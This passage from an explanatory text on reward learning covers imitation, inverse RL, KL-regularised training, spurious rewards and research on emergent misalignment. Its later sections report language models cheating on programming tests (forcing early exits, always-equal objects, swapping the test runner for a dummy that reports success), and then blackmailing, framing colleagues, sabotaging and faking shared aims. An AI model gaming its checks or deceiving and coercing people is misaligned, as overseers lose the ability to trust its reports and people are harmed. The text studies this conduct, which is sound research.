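A cloned policy learns only from situations the demonstrator encountered. Suppose the cleaning robot makes a mistake on 1% of steps. If it always recovers at once, it will be off course for about 1 of the first 100 steps on average. But if a mistake takes it somewhere the owners never went, and it never finds its way back, the average rises to about 37. Researchers call this problem *compounding errors*. One remedy is to let the robot act and have a person take over when it goes wrong, so that the recordings include recoveries.

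A clone can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. If the robot has a light that comes on whenever the vacuum is running, the light predicts the owner's next action very well, since someone who is vacuuming usually continues. A policy that relies on the light will fit the recordings but never start vacuuming on its own. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this problem *causal confusion* in a 2019 paper.

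The recordings also contain human mistakes. Occasional ones may not matter, because a clone that always picks the most probable action ignores them. Hu, Wu and colleagues' Hanabi clone averaged 19.72 points when playing with itself, while the human games it learned from averaged 15.88. But such a clone will still copy mistakes that most people make. In chess, Go and Diplomacy, clones have often played worse than the people they copied. The cloning objective also does not favor better moves that no demonstrator made.

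### Turning demonstrations back into a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer what the demonstrator wanted to achieve. It looks for a reward function that explains the recorded behavior, then trains an agent on that reward. If the owners always drove to crumbs in the study, a clone may go there even when the crumbs are in the kitchen. An agent trained on an inferred reward for picking up crumbs will go to the kitchen, and may also find a faster route than the owners took.

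But many reward functions fit the same recordings. A reward for picking up crumbs fits, and so does a reward for running the vacuum in the study. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Demonstrations in more varied flats can rule out some candidates, just as more varied training levels can.

Mistakes cause a deeper ambiguity. Suppose an owner vacuums under the sofa in 73% of the recordings. A common assumption is that people usually, but not always, choose what they prefer:

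$$P(\text{vacuum}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta r}}$$

Here r is how much more the owner values vacuuming there than skipping it, and β measures how reliably the owner acts on that preference. A probability of 73% means that βr is about 1. The owner may care moderately and be fairly reliable (r = 1, β = 1), or care a lot and be careless (r = 10, β = 0.1). Or r and β could both be −1, meaning the owner would rather leave the crumbs but tends to do the opposite of what they want. More recordings would make the 73% estimate more precise but would not separate r from β.

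Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior won't reveal what the person wants. The perverse owner differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so the perverse explanation is hardly more complicated than the sensible one. To tell mistakes from preferences, researchers have to add assumptions that the demonstrations can't supply about how people go wrong, for example that they miss crumbs in the dark.

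### Demonstrations first, then reward

Another way to resolve the ambiguity is to ask people for a different kind of evidence. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes a person conveying an intention through "two feedback channels", demonstrations and preferences. The agent first imitated an expert on nine video games, then trained on a reward learned from comparisons of short clips, as the backflipping robot did. In most of the experiments, the comparisons were made by a program that had access to the true score, not by a person.

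Combining demonstrations with preferences beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where random exploration rarely succeeds, agents made no progress from preferences alone. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly. In Breakout, the researchers automatically ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early ones, which lowered the score because the expert had never used the game's best trick, tunnelling behind the wall.

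Robot developers now follow a similar order. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. According to *RL²-VLA* (2026), developers typically train these models to imitate large collections of demonstrations, using the cloning objective given earlier. $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence improved such a model with reward.

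The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. A second network learned to predict how much longer each task would take, and used its predictions to label each recorded action as helpful or unhelpful. The model learned to imitate both kinds, with the label as an extra input, so its operators could later ask for only helpful actions. After further demonstrations of a particular task, the robot practised it. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward was −1 per step with a large penalty for failing. In some attempts, an operator took over to correct mistakes.

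Demonstrations taught the robot most of what it needed for the easier tasks. Before any practice, its success rate at folding T-shirts and shorts was already close to the maximum. Two rounds of practice without corrections mainly made it faster, increasing the number of items it folded per hour by about 50%. Practice helped more with making espresso and folding a wider range of laundry, where it more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures. Corrections helped with large mistakes and showed the robot things it wouldn't have tried, but Amin and colleagues note that operators can't reliably use them to improve subtler qualities such as speed.

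Reward could also convey a specific wish that the robot had not reliably learned from the demonstrations. In one test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar faced up, and the shirt started in a position from which the model trained by imitation often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. It explored mostly through small random variations in its existing behavior, which was enough because it had already learned to fold a shirt from the demonstrations.

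## How does pretraining change what the reward has to say?

A language model starts reward training with far more skills than the shirt-folding robot had. It can already write programs, solve equations and imitate many kinds of writer, and the reward mostly changes how often it does each of these. The reward therefore has to convey much less than it would to a robot that starts with a table of zeros. But in cases the reward doesn't cover, the model's behavior depends on the habits it already had.

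### Multiplying the old probabilities

Developers often subtract the KL penalty from the reward, to keep the model close to its starting point. For a single prompt, training then looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

The sums run over all possible answers y, ρ is the pretrained model, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. An extra bit of probability on answer y changes the total at the rate r(y) − β ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) − β, so this rate must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the formula that came up with the sign-flip accident:

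$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation in full. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) proves that no other policy does as well as π* by rewriting the objective as β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. That divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Todorov and Kappen found this result in control theory in the 2000s, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

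Suppose a model is asked to write a program, and a set of tests decides its reward. Before training, it writes an honest solution 60% of the time, cheats 1% of the time by writing a program that simply contains the expected outputs, and fails the other 39%. The tests can't tell the honest solution from the cheat, so both earn 1 and a failure earns 0. With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the first two probabilities by e², or about 7.4, and leaves the third alone. That gives 4.43, 0.074 and 0.39, and dividing by their sum gives the second row of this table:

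| | Honest | Cheat | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 1% | 39% |
| Cheat earns 1, β = 0.5 | 90.5% | 1.5% | 8.0% |
| Cheat earns 1, β = 0.1 | 98.4% | 1.6% | about 0% |
| Cheat earns 1.5, β = 0.5 | 88.2% | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| Cheat earns 1.5, β = 0.1 | 28.8% | 71.2% | about 0% |

As long as the honest solution and the cheat get the same reward, the honest one stays exactly 60 times as likely as the cheat. The reward does not discourage cheating, but the model still rarely cheats because it rarely did before training. A different model that started with 31% honest solutions and 30% cheats would cheat about 45% of the time after training on the same reward with β at 0.5.

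The last row shows how this protection fails. The formula is equivalent to adding β ln ρ(y) to each answer's reward, much as the Hanabi agent added a term for how often people make a move. Odds of 60 to 1 for an honest solution then equal a reward advantage of β ln 60, which is about 2.05 when β is 0.5 and 0.41 when β is 0.1. A cheat that earns 0.5 more than an honest solution can overcome the second gap but not the first. So a weak penalty is fairly safe when cheats and honest solutions earn the same reward, but much less safe when cheats earn more.

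### Training without the penalty

Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the KL penalty on the grounds that it holds back long chains of reasoning. Without the penalty, a model that always solves the problem honestly, one that always cheats, and any mixture of the two all receive a reward of 1, so the objective doesn't favor any of them. With a very small penalty, the ideal result would instead be the pretrained model with its failures removed and its successes kept in the same proportions, which in the example is 98.4% honest and 1.6% cheating.

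The starting point still matters because it determines the path training takes. In the simplified setting described earlier, the push an answer gets is its probability times its advantage. The average reward in the example is 0.61, so the honest solution gets a push of 0.6 × 0.39 = 0.234 and the cheat gets 0.01 × 0.39 = 0.0039. The odds in favour of the honest solution therefore grow beyond 60 to 1. Here training exaggerates the model's existing tendencies, whereas the penalised optimum would have preserved them.

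Experiments with real models show the same tendency. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that reward training mainly reinforces answers the model was already likely to give, and that the problems it improves on are ones where a right answer was already likely. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) traces part of this to changes in the probabilities of individual words. Rewarding a likely word makes it more likely. Penalising an unlikely word also raises the probability of the most likely word, because most of the probability the penalised word loses goes to words that were already likely.

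Even with a penalty, real training may not reach the ideal policy, because a network can't represent every set of probabilities. Dymetman gives a small example with three right answers, to which the ideal policy gives shares of 20%, 44% and 36%. One imperfect policy keeps these proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the same right answer 88% of the time. If the penalty's weight, β, is below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher on the objective. Developers who want varied right answers therefore can't rely on a weak penalty to preserve that variety.

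### What the model never tries

A more basic limit, with or without the penalty, is that reward can reinforce only answers the model sometimes gives, as in the example of the robot with crumbs ten rooms away. In a run of 320,000 attempts, a cheat with a probability of 1% will turn up about 3,200 times. If its probability is one in ten million, it will probably never turn up, however large its reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that a model too weak to produce the trigger for a verifier's mistake can't exploit it. In one study they review, Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

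The same limit blocks behavior that the designers do want. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured it by rewarding models for writing one exact line, a film quotation about life being like a box of chocolates. They trained four models as they were, and then again after showing them some examples of the line to make it more likely:

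| Model | Before reward training | After | Before, with examples | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Before it had seen examples, the largest model never wrote the line, so it earned no reward and learned nothing. When Clay and colleagues instead trained the models beforehand to avoid the line, all four stayed at zero.

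We can measure pretraining's contribution in bits. Singling out a behavior that a model already shows with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. For Qwen2-7B, at 3.52%, that is about 5 bits. For a program that types letters and spaces at random, the 68-character line would take about 323 bits, and such a program would never earn its first reward. Similarly, for the honest programmer, removing the failures from a model that passes the tests 61% of the time takes less than 1 bit per problem, while specifying a working program from nothing would take an enormous number of bits.

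Some researchers conclude that reward training can only select among things a model could already do. In the best-known evidence, Yue and colleagues found that trained models outperform the original models when both get a few attempts at each problem, but that the original models catch up when both get many. Clay and colleagues argue that this limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards. They used a competition problem about how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it 3.92% of the time. Training with a reward only for the right answer raised this to 10.2%. When a second model also gave credit for each of five parts of the solution, the success rate rose to 92.2%, and Qwen combined partial steps into solutions that differed from the reference.

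Partial credit doesn't make the reward any easier to design. Someone had to know the solution to list its five parts, as with ideal reward shaping, so the reward now supplied information that the pretrained model lacked. Partial credit also wasn't enough for a version of the model that Clay and colleagues had trained to avoid the right answer. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem.

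A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so strictly speaking no answer is entirely new to it. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) therefore measures whether a solution is likely enough to appear within a fixed number of attempts. By that measure, training can add solutions that were previously too unlikely to appear. The practical measure is the one that matters to a designer, because a desirable behavior with a probability of one in a trillion is effectively unavailable.

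### Rewards from a coin toss

If pretraining supplies so much, a model might improve even when the reward carries no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

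In the first version of the paper, rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers gained 27.1 points, and rewarding incorrect answers gained 24.1. A reward based only on the format of an answer gained 13.8. Models from other families, such as Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, often gained nothing from such rewards.

Rewarding answers by coin toss should have no effect on average, because J, the measure of verifier accuracy introduced earlier, is 0. Any single run still changes the weights, since some answers will get more reward by chance. It is puzzling that these accidental changes should improve the model's mathematics.

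Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing Python code that it cannot run. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% after training on spurious rewards. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by co-author Nathan Lambert, adds that accuracy and the use of code rose together during training. On this view, training strengthened a habit that the model already had and that was associated with correct answers. Llama and OLMo did not have such a habit for training to strengthen.

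Training may not be necessary. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up, reports that a meaningless prompt around each question improved the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Some of the gain may also come from starting scores that were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies when they compared the starting scores in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations.

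### Three explanations for the gains

Shao and colleagues explain this by clipping, which limits how far one update can move the probability of a word. Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. Once a word's probability falls below the lower limit, only updates that raise it still take effect, and above the upper limit, only updates that lower it do. For a word that starts at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and the two effects roughly balance. For a word that starts at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which is impossible to reach, so only the lower limit can take effect and the bias is always upward. Words the model already favors therefore tend to become more likely, even when a coin flip decides the reward.

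Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that this effect is too weak to explain the rise in scores. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, clipping affected about 0.1% of words, and they estimate that the ordinary random updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Turning clipping off often improved the results, and turning it on sometimes made them worse. They found that clipping makes a model more confident over time, while training without it made this model less confident. But scores rose in some runs of both kinds, so greater confidence can't explain the gains either.

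A second possibility is that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released after Qwen, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word. On this account, random rewards help the model recall answers it had memorised but didn't reliably produce. The paper also found that the usual chat format lowers the model's score before training, so part of the apparent gain comes from the model adapting to the format.

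Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, traced the retrieval of memorised answers to layers 18 to 20 by copying internal activity from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer. They could increase or reduce the model's reliance on memorised answers by strengthening or weakening particular neurons. Llama showed no comparable pattern. Qwen improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that this smaller gain comes from better formatting or from abilities the model already had.

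To rule out memory, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Only correct rewards produced steady gains on them. Random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. This is good evidence that memory explains much of the gain on MATH-500, but the new problems also differ from the old ones in having answers with many decimal places. The model almost never got one exactly right, so random rewards had few correct answers to reinforce by chance.

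Chen and colleagues' explanation turns on exactly that point. In their analysis, a model that is usually right loses less to misplaced rewards, because it produces fewer wrong answers that the coin could favor. If n of G answers are right, the advantage that correct rewards would have given to the right answers, and that random rewards fail to give them, averages

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

For 16 answers, this is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when fourteen are. They tested the idea on a version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and it improved with random rewards. A smaller Qwen-Math model with 1.5 billion weights didn't improve, although it may have memorised the same test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also made little progress when they trained it on harder competition problems.

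These results show that memorised answers aren't sufficient and that the effect isn't unique to Qwen. Memory may still play a role, because the models behind the improved Llama also show signs of exposure to MATH-500. The calculation explains why a strong model's training is more stable under random rewards, but not why the model improves. Random rewards give right answers an average advantage of zero however strong the model is, so a strong model loses less only because it had less to learn from correct rewards.

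The choice of problems matters too. Clay and colleagues trained models with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with the narrow set, but with the broad set it barely changed on one mathematics test and got worse on another. OLMo 3 got worse with both. On the narrow set, its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions dropped by only two or three points. On the broad set, all three scores collapsed. Clay and colleagues conclude that repeating a few problems makes a model's habits on them more fixed. Qwen's habits, unlike OLMo's, happened to lead to right answers.

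Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. They also report that Qwen's gains mostly disappear on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model was released.

### The same answers and the same coin tosses

A more recent experiment separates the model from the answers it learns from. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took two versions of OLMo 2 that its developers had saved during training. One came from the end of pretraining on a broad collection of mostly web text. The other had read 5 billion more tokens, in a phase called mid-training that uses selected, higher-quality text. Mao and colleagues had each version write answers to generated arithmetic problems, assigned the rewards by coin toss, and then trained both versions on exactly the same answers and rewards. They repeated this 16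 times for each combination:

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Before training | Best run | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 points |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 points |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 points |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 points |

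The later version gained more on average from either set of answers. Chen and colleagues' argument can't explain this difference, because the coin favored the same wrong answers for both learners. Memorised test questions are also an unlikely cause, since a program generated the problems. Something in the later version's weights that its current score doesn't fully reflect made it respond differently to the same training.

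Random rewards are not a dependable way to train a model, because the gains vary widely between runs and between versions of the model. The run that reached 80% accounts for nearly all of the mean gain in its row, and the other fifteen gained less than half a point on average. When Mao and colleagues let models learn from their own new answers during training, the later version gained 26.8 points on average, but four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across twelve versions saved during mid-training, the mean gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and was above 10 for only three of them.

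Correct rewards worked far better than random ones when the model had the knowledge but could not yet use it easily. The version from the end of pretraining, which was at this middle stage, gained an average of 4.3 points with random rewards and 79.5 with correct ones. A much earlier version gained almost nothing from either. For a model at the middle stage, the reward still has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

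Mao and colleagues also tested what the prompt contributes. They replaced the questions with random tokens and again assigned rewards by coin toss. One condition kept the instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line, while the other made the whole prompt random. They trained a version of OLMo 2 that started at 20.5% on real problems, with 32 runs per condition. The best run with the instruction reached 68.5%, while every recorded score without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

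The instruction indicates what kind of task the developers have in mind, though not whether any answer is right. That is enough to make the model use its mathematical habits, which random updates can then strengthen or weaken. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may be shallow, for example a more reliable way of choosing words rather than a better understanding of arithmetic.

### Whose intention did the coin convey?

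Mao and colleagues prove that a random reward carries no information about which answers are correct. If nothing else in training depends on the verifier, replacing it with any other verifier doesn't change the probability of any training run. Like the two designers who wrote the same reward function, a developer who wanted correct answers and one who wanted wrong answers would get the same distribution of models if they used the same prompts and assigned rewards by coin flips with the same odds.

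The two developers could still choose different runs, one keeping the run that scored 80% and the other keeping the worst. Choosing one of 16 runs can convey up to 4 bits about what a developer wants, and this information comes from the answer key even though the rewards don't. The mean gains involve no such choice, which is one reason to trust them over the best runs.

These experiments all measure skills such as mathematics, programming and looking up facts, not values. Pretraining can give a model the ability both to solve a problem honestly and to cheat, and a higher mathematics score doesn't show which the model will prefer when both earn the same reward.

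Gains from spurious rewards change how we should interpret a successful training run. The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for general readers recommends testing several model families and including a run with spurious rewards for comparison. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, only about 8 points of the gain can be attributed to the rewards being correct.

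## Can the same reward teach a language model different values?

Pretraining gives a language model both skills and expectations about conduct, such as what kind of assistant would cheat on a test. Two models could therefore receive the same rewards for the same cheating and still behave differently elsewhere, depending on what their developers had told them about it.

### From faked tests to framed colleagues

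In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on programs with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to much broader misconduct.

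Those models had copied examples. Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same effect from reward in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or through made-up documents added to its training text. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own model training, where the cheats worked. One cheat ends the program before any test can fail, and another creates an object that counts as equal to everything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) describes the resulting misconduct as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's tests. The misconduct included sabotage, cooperation with malicious people, and pretending to share the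 developers' aims.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the wider misconduct.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with a public model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and the prompt described the available cheats. For the inoculated runs, they added that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". They then put the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model works for a trading firm and learns that its role will grow if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, so it has a reason to fabricate a violation. In another, it can use blackmail to stop the firm from installing a system that would detect misaligned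 thinking.

They averaged these results with eight scores from simulated conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The five ordinary cheating runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

### What an act implies about the actor

If every training prompt permits cheating, a model that always cheats and a model that cheats only with permission earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which one training produces.

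*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that when training data implies bad intent, the model shifts towards the kind of assistant that would have that intent. A prompt that accounts for the behavior in the data makes this shift unnecessary.

The probabilities in this example are made up, and a network need not calculate anything like them. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% probability to being a malicious assistant. A malicious assistant would cheat on 60% of problems and a well-meaning one on 2%, so one instance of cheating raises the probability of malice to about 23%. If the prompt permits cheating, a well-meaning assistant might cheat on 50% of problems, so one instance raises the probability only to 1.2%.

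Several of Tan and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They trained a model on the insecure programs with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" added, then tested it without the prompt. The model still wrote insecure code but showed far less general misconduct. A prompt describing the errors in the code also reduced the misconduct, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Training data containing only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also cause emergent misalignment, and the evil-assistant prompt reduced even that.

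The prompt works only if the model has already learned what it means. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a small model that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training.

A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompts tend to work better the more strongly they produce the unwanted behavior before training, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. In one experiment, every training example was a program hard-coded to pass the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. But small changes in wording can matter a great deal. To stop a model from flattering users who had made mathematical mistakes,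 "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

In Anthropic's experiments, the permission to cheat was in the prompt both when the model wrote its answers and when it was trained on them. *Recontextualisation* uses one prompt to produce the answers and a different one for the update. Wichers and colleagues propose a version for reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a normal prompt and the request to misbehave is added only for the update.

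Changing the prompt in the opposite direction can do harm. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong. A prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the wrong ones. The model wrote such special cases 28% of the time. The researchers discarded those answers, checked the rest by hand, and kept 146 honest solutions. They then trained the model on these solutions without that prompt.

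The model cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers trained it on the same honest solutions but kept the original prompt, it cheated less.

The difference probably came from the reasoning that accompanied the solutions. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, and in 32% the model said it intended to pass them. In one example, the model considered adding a special case for an incorrect test but then wrote the correct program. Because the encouraging prompt was removed for training, the model learned to think about the tests without being asked. This could outweigh the effect of the honest final answers, at least for a model that rarely cheated before training. GPT-4.1, which often cheated before training, cheated less after training on the same solutions, but still more than when the prompt was kept.

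The experiment trained the model to imitate selected answers instead of using reinforcement learning, and it covered only one kind of task. Azarbal and Gillioz think this effect is almost certainly not why commercial models cheat. But a verifier that scores only the final program would give all 146 answers full marks, so the same effect could occur even when the reward is always correct.

### What inoculation leaves behind

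An inoculated model may still have learned the misconduct and tied it to certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with questions that resembled the training data. Models that had inoculated training on examples behaved well under the usual questions but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the inoculation prompt in form, even if it meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but didn't disappear when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning, as they do in reinforcement learning.

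Diluting bad examples with good ones had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string. In another experiment, they trained the model on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes. It gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

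Some of inoculation's apparent success may come from using different prompts in training and testing. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, reproduced seven earlier experiments and added irrelevant prompts for comparison. One of these, which gave the model a chess player's persona, partly suppressed the general misconduct that usually follows training on bad medical advice. When they replaced a single inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, so that the model couldn't tie its behavior to one exact wording, the protection often became much weaker. They couldn't determine how much of inoculation's effect remains after accounting for the difference in prompts.

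A general permission to cheat may also be too vague. In *How Hard Is It to Inoculate Against Misalignment Generalization?* (2026), Arun Jose found that simple prompts that work in toy experiments don't scale to more realistic ones. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful behavior often fail to produce it, perhaps because the model refuses. Both studies trained models on fixed examples. General prompts may work better in reinforcement learning because the model writes the cheating answers itself after reading the permission, so they are bound to fit the prompt.

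### Models that cheat and otherwise behave normally

Inoculation is useful only if learning to cheat leads to other misconduct. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiments with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models reliably learned to cheat when the prompt described how, but other misconduct was less consistent. In the worst of these runs, it averaged 4.0% to 6.4% across several tests. For a small OLMo model that had learned about the cheats from documents, the average was 12.8% in one run, mostly because the model framed a colleague 65% of the time.

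Inoculation didn't clearly help here. The runs with prompts that encouraged or permitted cheating showed the most blackmail and framing. In a reply to a reader, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error make it hard to conclude much from these results.

Yudelson and Ivanov found even less spread from cheating to other misconduct. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of programming tasks without telling them about any cheats. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. At one point it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, including a game against a chess program. But they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests of wider misconduct, apart from some failures on the blackmail test that Kimi had also shown before training.

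Both models developed emergent misalignment when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them on examples of insecure code, so they aren't immune to it. One possibility is that training on varied tasks teaches a model many separate tricks, while repeating a few cheats teaches it that it is a cheater. Another is that documents about reward hacking present it as a single trait, which the model then associates with malice. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may also have a weaker sense of who the assistant is, which would make them less likely to generalize from doing something bad to "I am a bad model".

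### Constitutions and other documents

Developers can try to shape these associations before reward training begins, by writing down the conduct they want and training the model on it. Anthropic publishes such a document, *Claude's Constitution*, for its Claude models. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behavior Anthropic intends and write that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process". Jose and Stastny note that it includes an inoculation of its own.

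A constitution can influence a model in two ways. A second model can grade the first model's answers against the constitution's principles, so the principles enter through the reward. Or the first model can learn to predict text about the constitution, as it does with other text in pretraining, without any reward.

In a May 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that the second method worked well. Training Claude on documents about the constitution, or on stories about AIs that behave admirably, improved its conduct, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Training it on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas reduced its misconduct to zero on a test where it had to act alone, using software tools.

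OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the first best and the second worst. In most tests of ordinary conversation, the first two behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, including impossible programming problems that tempt it to cheat, the copies did not differ significantly on average.

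The OpenAI documents were fictional scenarios rather than explanations of what a particular model should value, and the researchers deliberately left out safety training. Either factor might explain why the results differed.

Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could replace an inoculation prompt. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model came to describe reward hacking favorably, even when challenged in a debate. Then they trained it on the flawed programming tests without an inoculation prompt. Its misconduct scores in four runs were between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than the scores in the five ordinary cheating runs, which didn't use the documents. If the documents had no effect, the four runs with them would all score highest by chance only 1 time in 126, or less than 1% of the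 time.

The documents could create a new association, however. In a separate experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat then made the model rely more on consequences when reasoning about ethical questions, an effect that didn't appear without the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked cheating with malice, and that a few hundred million tokens were too few to break the link. They tested only one model, and companies may use far more text. But the result is a reason to be careful about relying on a model's stated opinions, since this model approved of reward hacking in every interview and still behaved worse after learning to do it.

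### When the reward contradicts the instructions

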